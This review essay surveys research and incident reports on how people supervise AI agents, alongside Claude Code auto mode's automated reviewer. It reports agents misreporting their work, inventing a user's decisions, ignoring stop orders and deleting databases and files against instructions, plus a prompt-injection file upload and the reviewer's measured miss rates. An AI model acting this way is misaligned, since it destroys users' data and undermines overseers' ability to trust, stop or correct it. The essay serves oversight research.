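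The Transluce Docent Team's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) used a stricter standard. It had a model look for agents that made their work sound more complete or better tested than the log supported, and counted a case as severe if the overstatement was flagrant or had serious consequences. It found severe cases in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions.

In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview the user about a design. Its question tool was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent invented the user's choices, saved them as decisions for other agents to follow, and presented a summary of what the user had supposedly decided. The user noticed only because they couldn't remember being asked anything.

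### Failures that users noticed

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 coding sessions for episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. A model identified 16,118 episodes, and two experts who checked a sample of 200 judged 93% to be genuine. The study is not fully independent of the others, because 5,785 of the sessions came from SWE-chat.

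In 22.58% of the episodes, the agent misreported its own work, usually by claiming success too early. It violated an explicit instruction in 38.33% and went beyond the request on its own initiative in 10.20%. These categories overlap. For example, an agent sometimes ignored a condition and then reported that it had met it.

In most episodes, the developer lost only time or trust in the agent. Tang and colleagues found just 11 with damage that was hard to reverse, including one in which an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work. The low number of serious coding accidents is reassuring, though it includes only those that users noticed and mentioned. Tang and colleagues warn against concluding that the agents are safe, because developers may have caught problems before they spread.

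The paper also reports that 91.49% of the episodes with a visible resolution needed the developer to push back, while agents corrected themselves in 2.99%. These figures are not strong evidence that agents depend on human supervision, because the method made a result like this almost certain. An episode entered the dataset only if the developer objected, so a mistake that the agent fixed before anyone complained would usually not appear. In addition, only 9.33% of the episodes had a visible resolution.

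The rate of episodes per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Misreporting made up a growing share of episodes, but because the overall rate fell, agents weren't necessarily misreporting more often. The growth in that share was no longer statistically reliable when the researchers analyzed code editor and terminal agents separately. Instruction violations made up a growing share of episodes in both groups.

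When agents in the terminal harmed the system, the harm reached outside services or other external systems in 7.82% of cases, compared with 1.60% for agents in code editors. The two groups used different products for different tasks, so the terminal itself may not be the cause. But the difference matters because damage outside the project is harder to undo, and users are least likely to follow terminal agents step by step, since these agents tend to work on their own for longer.

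All of these sessions involve programming, where users can run the code and see whether it works. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich looked for similar data on other kinds of computer work, but one of the two collections they considered had no written reports from the agents, and they ran out of time to process the other. A Cowork user has fewer ways to discover a mistake. In the invoice example, a user who noticed their notes were missing and complained would add one episode to a dataset like Tang and colleagues'. If the same user never opened `summary.csv`, the session with the leaked bank details would look like a success.

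## Interviews and surveys: how users say they supervise

Logs record which prompts users approved, but not what they read beforehand or why they approved them, so researchers have to ask. Most of the users they have interviewed or surveyed are programmers.

### Reading, skimming and approving by default

The most detailed answers come from Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, using answer options drawn from the interviews. The 107 who had noticed agents asking for permission, or weren't sure, went on to answer questions about permissions and oversight. They could choose several answers:

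| What respondents said they do | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| Read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when necessary | 69.2% |
| Check the result afterwards | 52.3% |
| Set limits beforehand | 50.5% |
| Let the agent run with little active monitoring | 40.2% |

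Fewer than half of the users say they read the requests carefully. One interviewee who reads them carefully called it exhausting, and another said that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster. Some look at only one part of a request, such as the file name (31.8%) or the command or title (25.2%).

The shares also overlap, since at least ten people said both that they interrupt the agent and that they let it run with little monitoring, presumably on different jobs. About 70% watch more closely when the work is important or risky, and 31.8% relax once the agent has done well several times. One interviewee said that with only three hours to deliver something, they wouldn't read anything and would just test it before shipping.

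Respondents were most careful with requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges (76.6%) and with requests they didn't expect (63.6%). These are sensible priorities. In the invoice task, they would lead a user to check `rm *.txt` closely, but they would help less with the email to Dana, because the user expects it. Nearly all respondents (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access, which is still risky because an agent that reads the bank details could then leak them.

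Of 115 respondents, 73.0% said they fully understood what their agents do, while 62.6% doubted that agents do what they say they are doing. At least 41 people must have said both. The two answers can be consistent, since someone who understands agents well has good reason to doubt their reports. But "fully" is probably too strong, because almost half of the interviewees, who answered in their own words, described partial or no understanding. Some felt sure only of what they could see in the output. Salerno and colleagues warn that people usually overrate their understanding, although they say the interviews and the survey aren't directly comparable.

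### Planning instead of watching

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. The developers did some supervision at all four points, from setting limits beforehand to reviewing the result, but they rarely monitored a run in real time. Most never deliberately looked at the agent's reasoning, and those who looked at it or at the action log usually only glanced.

Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that planning had made watching less necessary. The developers split large jobs into small pieces that finished quickly, touched few files and could be tested separately. They also had good reasons to avoid repairs. After each fix, they felt they had to review all the code again in case the agent had changed something else. Correcting the agent mid-run was unreliable, and one developer had to stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start over.

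When planning, developers didn't always know how much detail an agent needed, and some felt they had little control over how it worked, whatever they told it. Most relied on the prompt for each task, although the more experienced ones thought standing instructions made a big difference to quality.

These interviews fit poorly with Anthropic's conclusion that experienced users approve less and watch more, since 12 of the 17 participants used agents daily for work and they mostly didn't watch. However, 12 of the 17 also worked at Microsoft, they gave their agents fairly small tasks, and agents have changed a lot since mid-2025. In the later survey, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt their agents, but people can interrupt without having watched. The developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study, for example, reacted to cues such as an unusually long run or a large number of turns.

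### Four shortcuts

The developers talked most about reviewing finished work, and Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts that they used to get through it.

One way to review an agent's work was to treat its plan as a faithful guide to what it had done. A developer who did this looked at the plan and the result and said, "I don't care what it does in between." Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents often abandon planned steps, so this kind of review is risky.

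Developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Test results are much quicker to read than code, but several developers pointed out that this method is only as reliable as the tests. The silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, for example, all passed the automated checks.

A third habit was looking for anything odd while skimming summaries, lists of functions and the agent's explanations. One developer checked whether the changes matched the reasons the agent gave for them. This can expose an inconsistency, but it can miss a misunderstanding of the task, because the agent's reasons and changes may still match.

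Developers tended to trust the agent in areas they didn't know. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the code "looked legit". These developers usually worked in areas they knew, but to a non-programmer using Cowork, any command that appears on the screen is unfamiliar.

Dhanorkar and colleagues reasonably don't regard the shortcuts as laziness, since reading everything would use up much of the time the agent saves. The developers also supervised more closely when the stakes were higher. One approved every line of serious software, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype.

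### Users who are not programmers

Far less is known about everyone else. *What Did It Actually Do?* (Peng and Li, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, and similar systems. They ranged from people with little technical knowledge to experts who had installed such agents themselves, and some had only considered using one.

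Twelve of the 16 participants could say that the agent was risky but not how. They were particularly confused by "skills", add-ons that give an agent new abilities and are often written by strangers. Participants weren't sure whether a skill was a set of written instructions or a program that would run on their computer. Many thought of files and passwords as things to protect but forgot about browser data, system settings and programs left running in the background. Some also assumed that the agent would stop and ask before each important step. That is a bad assumption in auto mode, because a user who is waiting for a question may not be watching.

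Some of the less technical participants protected themselves by having someone else install the agent. This may well make the setup safer, but the helper won't be there when the agent misreads a request.

What participants wanted most was a way to find out afterwards what had happened. "I may have no idea what else it changed", one said. Peng and Li therefore designed AgentTrace, a display that shows what the agent did in order, what it touched, what permission it had, why it took each step and what changes remain. They tested a mock-up on 12 other people, who examined three finished runs with it and with an ordinary summary and simplified log:

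| Measure | Summary and log | AgentTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions answered correctly | 61.3% | 84.7% |
| Risky actions identified, out of 5 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Score for planning the clean-up, out of 4 | 1.6 | 3.4 |

With the summary and log, people tended to notice obvious steps, such as installing a package, and miss less obvious ones, such as changing a settings file. The improvement is large for such a small trial, and more encouraging than Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' result, where a better display raised people's confidence in wrong answers. But Peng and Li told participants to look for risky actions, and their design lets the display highlight them. A real product would have to identify which actions to highlight. The display would also come too late to stop the email to Dana, although it could help a user recover deleted files or remove unwanted software.

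Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) came closest to surveying the general public in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*. They asked 289 American adults who had used AI before to rate nine tasks each from a set of 45, ranging from booking travel to support with emotional distress. People often wanted the agent to do much of the work while they stayed involved or kept the final say. They were more willing to hand over travel and communication than health or professional tasks. The practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' study were warier about communication, and 58.9% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. The questions differed, so the contrast is only suggestive, but the public may be more willing than programmers to delegate something like the email to Dana. Wheeler and colleagues asked about preferences, so people who said they wanted the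 final say might still not read the email before it goes out.

*Assistant or Actor?* (2026) describes 20 sessions in which students used OpenClaw, but it doesn't fill the gap because the 64 people screened for it were mostly studying computer science. Before the sessions, 15 of the 20 students were worried about security and unintended actions, and 14 were worried about the privacy of their files or accounts.

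Reddit is a much larger but less controlled source. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, had a language model label 73,093 first-person posts about OpenClaw by what mattered to the writer and whether they got it. Writers usually got what they wanted from the agent's output, but mostly didn't when supervising it. People often post because they are frustrated, so this shows that supervision is a frequent complaint, but not how most users feel about it.

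### What users treat as a warning sign

For a broader list of what bothers users, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 6,623 complaints about agents' conduct from Reddit and sorted them into 23 kinds. The commonest was an agent that kept running without getting anywhere (15.4%), followed by ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%), departing from the expected course or an agreed plan (11.5%) and reporting work it hadn't done (10.3%). Acting outside the task accounted for 7.5%. These are complaints, often made after the event, but together with the interviews they show what users look out for. Anthropic's two signs for Cowork, unmentioned files or websites and a growing task, cover only part of it:

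| What users notice | Do Anthropic's two signs cover it? |
|---|---|
| A request that seems unrelated to the task | Yes |
| Changes to files or projects outside the request | Yes |
| A departure from the agreed plan | Only if the agent also goes beyond the request |
| A claim to have changed something, with no change shown | No |
| A long run without progress | No |
| A request to delete something or gain higher privileges | Not by itself |

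The two signs that Anthropic chose match users' experience. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it also changed others. In the survey, 67.3% of respondents were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task.

Of the signs that Anthropic leaves out, the most useful for Cowork is probably when the agent claims to have done something but nothing has visibly changed. Users can check for this without technical knowledge when they return to a finished task. A long run is harder to interpret, because Anthropic encourages people to leave Cowork working while they do something else.

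Another of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said they had refused several of Codex's requests while debugging. After a while, Codex stopped asking but carried on working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusals. A user could easily take this silence to mean that everything was fine.

Mittal and colleagues also gave 73 experienced agent users written examples of the 23 kinds of failure. The failures that users rated as more serious tended to be the ones they thought were harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61). They rated bypassing a security control and exposing private information as the most serious. Only one of the 14 people asked about exposed information said they had experienced it. Such exposure may be rare, but a user whose agent emailed bank details in `summary.csv` might also answer no because they hadn't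 noticed.

People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who hadn't experienced it but thought it could happen. Mittal and colleagues suggest that experience makes a risk seem smaller. The difference probably has a simpler cause as well, which is that people can only report the failures they noticed.

### Stated care and recorded approvals

Anthropic's records show that users approve 93% to 97% of permission prompts, while 47.7% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents say they read them carefully. The respondents' answers may still be accurate, because they weren't the same people and careful readers can also approve most prompts. Similarly, 69.2% can truthfully say that they interrupt their agents even if the logs show that users interrupt few turns, since the survey didn't measure how often people interrupt.

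The survey itself contains better evidence of exaggeration. In a separate question, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, so at least 24 people claimed close attention without claiming to read the requests carefully. Some may have meant they concentrate on the risky requests. Even so, a small difference in wording changed the apparent share of careful users by more than 20 percentage points.

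Users' memories of failures are also unreliable. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 people to recall a time when an agent had let them down, before showing them any examples. Only 36 described a specific failure of the kind being studied, and together the answers covered 14 of the 23 kinds. After they saw examples, at least one person identified each kind as something they had experienced. How often people recalled a kind of failure unprompted was almost unrelated to how many had experienced it (a correlation of −0.06). An interviewer who only asks what has gone wrong will therefore miss many failures.

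People also can't report lapses they never noticed. Before their coding experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 students and professionals about times when they had accepted an AI's work without checking it properly. Some had done so deliberately, and one called it a problem of discipline rather than awareness. Others realised only later, one of them when an AI cited an article that didn't exist. Another admitted that they might not notice at all when busy. Someone like that could honestly describe themselves as careful if nothing visibly went wrong.

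Answers that make the speaker look bad are easier to believe. People have little reason to invent a habit of approving by default, so the 20.6% who admit to it is more likely to be too low than too high for this group. Salerno and colleagues think the same of the 33.6% who say they have become less careful. These figures may not apply to other users, because the researchers recruited volunteers through professional contacts and social media. Interviews are also the best source for what people believe, such as the expectation that an agent will stop and ask, which researchers could not learn from a log of clicks. To find out how careful people really are, researchers would need to ask them about their habits and then observe how the same people handle a dangerous action during their own work.

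## Case reports: where supervision failed

Case reports describe people who faced a dangerous action during their own work, with their own files at stake. None of the experiments reproduced those conditions. The drawback of case reports is that nearly all of them were written because something went wrong.

### 290 reports of damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* draws on 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. It excludes duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. Of the 290 reports, 205 came from GitHub and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of security flaws. Claude Code accounted for 97 and Codex for 61.

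The researchers classed only 158 of the 290 reports as incidents with confirmed harm. They classed 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses that nobody had shown to cause damage. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed the agent's labels.

Failures of user review contributed to the incidents in 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. At least six reports involved both. The researchers blame the number of prompts, which can reach hundreds in a session.

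The count doesn't establish that auto-approve causes the accidents. The 80 reports involving auto-approve are 28% of the total, and by June 2026 about a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with the permission checks off, so auto-approve may be hardly more common in the reports than in ordinary use. The comparison is rough because the reports cover 13 products and an earlier period, and some users may not have mentioned their settings. The researchers also found fault with the products' own safeguards in 218 reports and with the model in 168, so many of the accidents had more than one cause.

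### What a short command can authorise

The researchers give `python3 setup.py` as an example of an uninformative prompt. Like the command that ran `totals.py`, it shows none of the code it starts. The name suggests routine installation, but the prompt would look the same if the file deleted a folder or sent a password to a stranger.

Opening `setup.py` first isn't always enough to protect a careful user. The researchers also describe an agent that runs `cargo build`, an ordinary command for assembling a program written in the language Rust. Most programs include components that other people wrote, and a component can include its own script that runs during the build. Here, a malicious script reads the user's key for logging in to other computers and changes the command line's settings. The user approved only `cargo build`, which looks harmless. The agent's self-report wouldn't help, because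 the agent has no information about what the script did either.

Longer permission prompts can lead users to approve more than the task requires. When the researchers told Codex to replace one word in a file, it asked permission to run a script that checked that the file existed, made the change and searched for the result. One option was to approve the script and not be asked again about `sed -i`, which edits files in place. A user who chose this would also give up the chance to review later edits of the same kind, probably including edits to other files.

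A plain-language request can mislead too. According to *AI apologizes for deleting family photos*, a repost of a Futurism story, a man used Cowork to organise his wife's computer. Cowork asked permission to delete temporary Office files, then deleted family photos. He said he had managed to save almost 27,000 files. The source is weak evidence, but most people would approve the request he describes.

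### Noticing the damage

Where a report made clear whether the user noticed the harm, 83% of users noticed immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% were unaware. These figures are hard to compare with the much worse results of the experiments, because noticing at once that a folder is gone doesn't prevent the loss, and people who never notice don't file reports. The 8% are in the data only because security researchers reported those cases.

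Users could not fully recover from the harm in 40% of the reports where the outcome was known. Recovery took substantial effort in another 29% and was easy in 31%. Where the agent's reaction to the harm was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account, such as invented test results, in 11%.

### An agent that did not stop when told

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest what to archive or delete from her inbox. She told it not to act until she said so. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the same arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox.

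The real inbox was much larger. Yue said that its size triggered compaction, in which an agent condenses the earlier part of a long session to make room, and that her instruction was lost as a result. This is a known fault. In 28 of the 290 reports, an instruction had dropped out of the agent's working memory, so a better model could not have followed it either.

Willison reproduced her posts and described her screenshot of the conversation. At 6:00 PM she asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she repeated the order in capitals. It kept issuing commands, including one it had labelled a "nuclear option" for clearing everything before 15 February that wasn't on its keep list. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes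 her telling the agent afterwards that it stopped only when she killed every process on the machine.

Goldman wrote that the agent deleted the entire inbox, but the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails. The screenshot doesn't show how many the agent had deleted by 6:00.

Yue did more or less what Anthropic asks of Cowork users. She noticed that the agent had left its task and told it to stop within about a minute. The trace was also unusually easy to read, since it included the phrase "nuclear option". The means of stopping the agent failed, so a more attentive or more expert user would probably have lost emails too. Yan also concludes from the case that an instruction in plain language isn't an enforced limit. If the email program had required a click before each deletion, it would not have mattered that the agent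 had lost her instruction.

### An attack that asked for nothing

In PromptArmor's demonstration against Cowork, by contrast, the user had almost nothing to react to. Hidden instructions led Cowork to upload a user's file to an attacker. Apostol (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*, notes that the attack needed no additional approval. The only sign was a collapsed block in the trace, and once the upload had run, it was too late to stop it.

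The timeline matters more for deciding who should be responsible. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic's Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* recounts that the same weakness became known in Claude Code in October 2025, and that PromptArmor said Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it. By 16 January, two days after PromptArmor published, Anthropic was preparing updates to Cowork's virtual machine. The weakness had been on record for about three months, while new Cowork users had only general advice to watch for suspicious actions.

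This was a demonstration by a security company, and no customer is known to have lost a file this way.

### A run stopped in time, and the one that followed

The most useful case for judging pattern monitoring comes from Alexey Grigorev, who teaches programmers online and writes as alexeyondata. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* describes how, on the evening of 26 February 2026, he stopped Claude Code once but failed to stop it later, when it mattered more.

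Grigorev was moving a small website to Amazon's cloud with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure. Terraform records what it has built in a state file. He had changed computers and left that file on the old one, so Terraform ran as if nothing had been built. He had also decided to put the site in the same setup as his live course platform, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude had advised him to keep them separate.

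| What Claude was doing | What Grigorev did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Creating a long list of resources | Stopped it and asked why there were so many | Some duplicates, nothing lost |
| Deleting the duplicates, by its own account | Left it working and fetched the state file from his old computer | No known harm |
| Unpacking the old files and replacing the current state file with the old one | Didn't notice | Terraform's record now listed the live platform |
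| Announcing that it would run `terraform destroy` because that would be "cleaner and simpler" | Let it run, because it "looked logical" | The database, the rest of the platform and the automatic backups were gone |

Of these cases, the early stop comes closest to a person watching an agent and stepping in before any serious harm. He knew that the infrastructure already existed, so he could tell that a long list of new resources made no sense without having to judge any single command. This worked, and it is very close to Anthropic's advice to watch for a task that grows beyond the request.

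Within an hour, Grigorev saw a much more dangerous command and didn't stop it, even though its name contained the word "destroy". He had asked for the duplicates to be deleted, and Claude's reason made sense if the state file listed only those duplicates. The participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study similarly accepted wrong answers because the steps seemed logical. To see the danger, Grigorev would have had to connect the command with the replaced file, whose replacement had looked like housekeeping.

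Terraform normally requires confirmation before it destroys anything, but Grigorev describes the command in his timeline as auto-approved. A prompt listing a database among the things to be deleted might well have stopped him.

He got the data back after 24 hours because Amazon's support staff found a copy he couldn't see. He accepts the blame and no longer relies mainly on watching agents for protection. Agents no longer run commands in his Terraform setup. He reviews each plan and carries out every destructive action himself, and he has added deletion protection and separate backups.

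### Harm in seconds

Jer Crane, founder of the car-rental software company PocketOS, had no time to intervene. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports his account that on 24 April 2026 a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds, with one request to the company's cloud provider. SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds* reports that the agent had encountered a credential mismatch in a test environment and used an access token with very broad permissions. The mismatch was a possible warning, but the next visible step may have been the deletion. Chandler (2026) notes in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent had been told not to run destructive commands unless asked.

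In the second half of the year, several similar complaints appeared about GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July. In eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, the developer Joey Kudish says the model finished his task correctly and then began a cleanup he hadn't requested. It gave a sub-agent a wrong or incomplete path, and the sub-agent started deleting files from his home directory, the folder that holds a user's documents and settings. He had backups. The investor Matt Shumer lost almost all the files on his Mac.

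OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said the deletions most often happened in full access mode, with neither the sandbox nor the automated reviewer on (quoted in Willison, 16 July 2026). The model tried to make `$HOME`, the label for the user's home directory, refer to a temporary folder, but deleted the real home directory by mistake. Even a programmer reading the trace could miss this, because a command to delete `$HOME` may look the same whichever folder the label refers to.

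鹭羽 (2026), in *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac*, retells an incident from OpenAI's own use of the model, based on OpenAI's documentation. A user asked the model to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers) numbered 1, 2 and 3. The model couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose 5, 6 and 7, ended the programs running on them and deleted working copies of code. This mistake was easier to see because nobody needed to understand code to recognize the wrong numbers, but the user still objected only after the deletions had begun. The model then stopped and acknowledged that unsaved work on one machine might be lost.

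In September, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. The agent was repairing software for analysing stock options, and most of its jobs went well. While rebuilding a test environment, it encountered Windows junctions, which are pointers to folders stored elsewhere. It treated them as ordinary folders and followed them into the live project, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. The deletion also ruined the project's saved history. At that average speed, a user who took ten seconds to notice and react would have lost about 4,700 files. The developer has since deleted the post, so these details come from press accounts of it.

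Sometimes the first sign of a problem is an error caused by the damage. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user describes asking Codex to remove unnecessary files from a project folder. They realised it was deleting the whole drive only when "permission denied" errors appeared for files it couldn't delete. They lost about 700 GB.

### How much warning there was

Set against the six assumptions behind Anthropic's advice, the cases failed at different points:

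| Case | First sign the user could have seen | What remained after it | Assumptions that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue's email | Unapproved commands, by 6:00 PM | At least three minutes, in which typed orders had no effect | Stopping works in time |
| Cowork demonstration | A collapsed block in the trace | Nothing, once the upload ran | The display is legible; trouble shows as a pattern; the user is the right party |
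| Grigorev's database | Claude replacing the state file | Very few steps, including a destroy command that Claude announced | The display is legible; trouble shows as a pattern |
| PocketOS | A login problem in a test environment | One request, nine seconds | Trouble shows as a pattern; stopping works in time |
| OpenAI's virtual machines | The wrong machine numbers | Enough to stop the run, but perhaps not to save all the work | Stopping works in time, in part |
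| 48,218 files | None reported | 103 seconds at most | Trouble shows as a pattern; stopping works in time |

Most of the accounts in the table don't mention whether users were watching. Yue was clearly following her agent when she told it to stop, and Grigorev was reading Claude's messages when it announced the destroy command, but watching alone did not prevent data loss in either case. Lack of expertise was not the main problem, since everyone whose job is known works with software or AI.

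When a user has only seconds to react, delaying the harm may help more than making them more attentive. The researchers who collected the 290 reports built YoloFS, which holds an agent's file changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and needed the user less. A user would still have to spot the bad changes in the final list, but could take as long as they liked. Holding changes back can't help once an agent has read a secret, so YoloFS asks the user before letting an agent open sensitive files. YoloFS also wouldn't have helped Yue, Grigorev or Crane, whose data was on other companies' servers.

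### What case reports leave out

These cases don't show how often supervision fails. The 290 reports span about two years and cover products with millions of users, which would mean a tiny rate if people reported every accident, but they surely don't. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, OpenAI describes the July deletions as extremely rare, occurring in "a handful" of cases. OpenAI hasn't published the number of sessions in full access mode, which is needed to calculate a rate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published a week before Sottiaux's statement, had already reported that the model went beyond users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5 did, though at low absolute rates.

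The cases that reach the press are also unusually dramatic. Deletions dominate the well-known cases because people notice a missing database within a day. Leaks are probably underrepresented, since someone who receives a leaked file has no reason to report it.

The cause of a known loss can remain uncertain. In October 2026, an agent with access to a production server reportedly deleted the finished edit of a season of the Swedish version of *The Challenge*, weeks before broadcast. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* attributes this to unnamed sources of the newspaper Aftonbladet. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor" rather than AI. Both accounts could be partly right, since somebody presumably gave the agent its access, and the programme director also blamed a failed backup system. An agent's apology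 doesn't establish the cause either. OpenClaw told Yue that it had violated her instruction, but if the instruction had been lost, the apology describes what happened without explaining why.

Near misses are the largest gap in these case reports, because a user who stops an agent in time usually has nothing to recover and little reason to write about it. Grigorev's well-judged first intervention is public only because he lost his database later the same evening. There is no way to tell from these cases how many other users stopped an agent in time.

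## Automated review in the user's place

Several agents in the case reports did their damage before anyone could have pressed Escape. An automated reviewer checks an action before it runs, so it doesn't depend on how quickly the user reacts, and it doesn't get tired of prompts. Vendors now use models to approve or block individual actions, and other systems to search the records of many sessions for signs of trouble.

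The best-documented automated reviewer is the one in Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic first offered auto mode as a research preview on the Team plan (*Auto mode for Claude Code*). On 14 August 2026, it made auto mode the default for new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans, and in late October it began doing the same in most of its other apps.

### How auto mode decides

Many actions never reach the reviewer. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or force a prompt. It then allows read-only actions and edits to files in the working folder, except for sensitive files such as its own settings. Almost everything else goes to the reviewer, including most commands that change something. Auto mode suspends broad allow-rules, such as one covering every Python command.

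The reviewer is a separate model, by default Claude Sonnet 5, and Anthropic designed the check in two stages. First the model, instructed to block if in doubt, gives a yes-or-no verdict without reasoning. If it allows the action, the action runs. If not, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision. The first stage takes little enough compute to use on every action that needs review, and the second removes most of the first stage's false alarms.

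The reviewer receives the user's messages, any standing instructions and Claude's actions, apart from simple lookups. It doesn't receive Claude's messages, so that Claude can't persuade it to approve something. It also doesn't receive the results of actions, because an attacker's planted instructions would arrive in them. A separate program scans those results and warns Claude about anything suspicious. When Anthropic tried giving the reviewer both Claude's messages and the results, it became worse at catching overreach. A version that received only the actions missed the least overreach, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

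In the invoice task, the reviewer would have information that a user reading a prompt often lacks. When an agent writes a program and then runs it, Anthropic instructs the reviewer to judge what the program does. The reviewer would therefore have both the text of `totals.py` and the words "totals only", which should be enough to recognise that the email would send Dana too much. A default rule also blocks sending sensitive details that the user hasn't authorised for that recipient.

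The deletion would be harder to judge. The reviewer wouldn't receive the list of files from action 1, so it couldn't know that `notes.txt` existed. The default rules also leave the case unclear, since they block destroying files that existed before the session but allow file operations in the working folder.

Some of the other default rules would have applied to accidents in the case reports. One blocks `terraform destroy`, the command that deleted Grigorev's database. The reviewer also enforces limits that the user states in conversation, such as "wait until I review before deploying", until the user lifts them. But Anthropic warns that such a limit can disappear when a long session is condensed, as Yue said happened to her instruction. Anthropic recommends a deny rule in the settings for a firm guarantee.

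When the reviewer blocks an action, Claude receives a reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets prompts again. This pause is a simple form of pattern monitoring, because it is triggered by a series of blocked actions rather than a single one. It counts only actions that the reviewer blocks, so an agent whose harmful actions all get through will never trigger it. It also produces false alarms, because repeated blocks, according to Anthropic, usually mean that the reviewer lacks information about the user's systems.

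Some unattended runs have nobody to prompt. When Anthropic described the design in March, Claude Code ended such a run at the limit. It now blocks the action and lets Claude continue working.

### Measured errors

In March, Anthropic published error rates for the first stage alone and for the complete check:

| Test | First stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
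| Misses on 52 real cases of overreach | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts at data theft | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes auto mode much less annoying but lets through more of the dangerous actions. That may be a reasonable tradeoff, because many users would probably go back to running the agent without any checks if the reviewer stopped one in 12 harmless actions.

The 17% is the most relevant figure for everyday accidents, but it represents only about nine misses in 52 cases. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they leave out any overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage. The reviewer has since moved to a newer model, and its current error rates may be different.

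In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't authorised it to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the reviewer's instructions, but the drawbacks of every change it tried outweighed the benefits.

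Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later tested auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had not had access to. Of these attacks, the reviewer now caught about half of the ones it had previously missed and missed about 2% of the ones it had previously caught. The miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic doesn't report whether false alarms also rose.

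A low false-alarm rate can still add up over a session. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how three of Anthropic's customers use auto mode. At one, the software company Gusto, roughly 10% of sessions included a block, which Vorwerck treats as evidence that the reviewer is useful. But if a typical session sent 26 harmless actions to the reviewer, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would alone produce at least one block in about 10% of sessions (1 − 0.996²⁶ ≈ 0.10). Someone would have to check the blocked actions to know how useful the blocks were.

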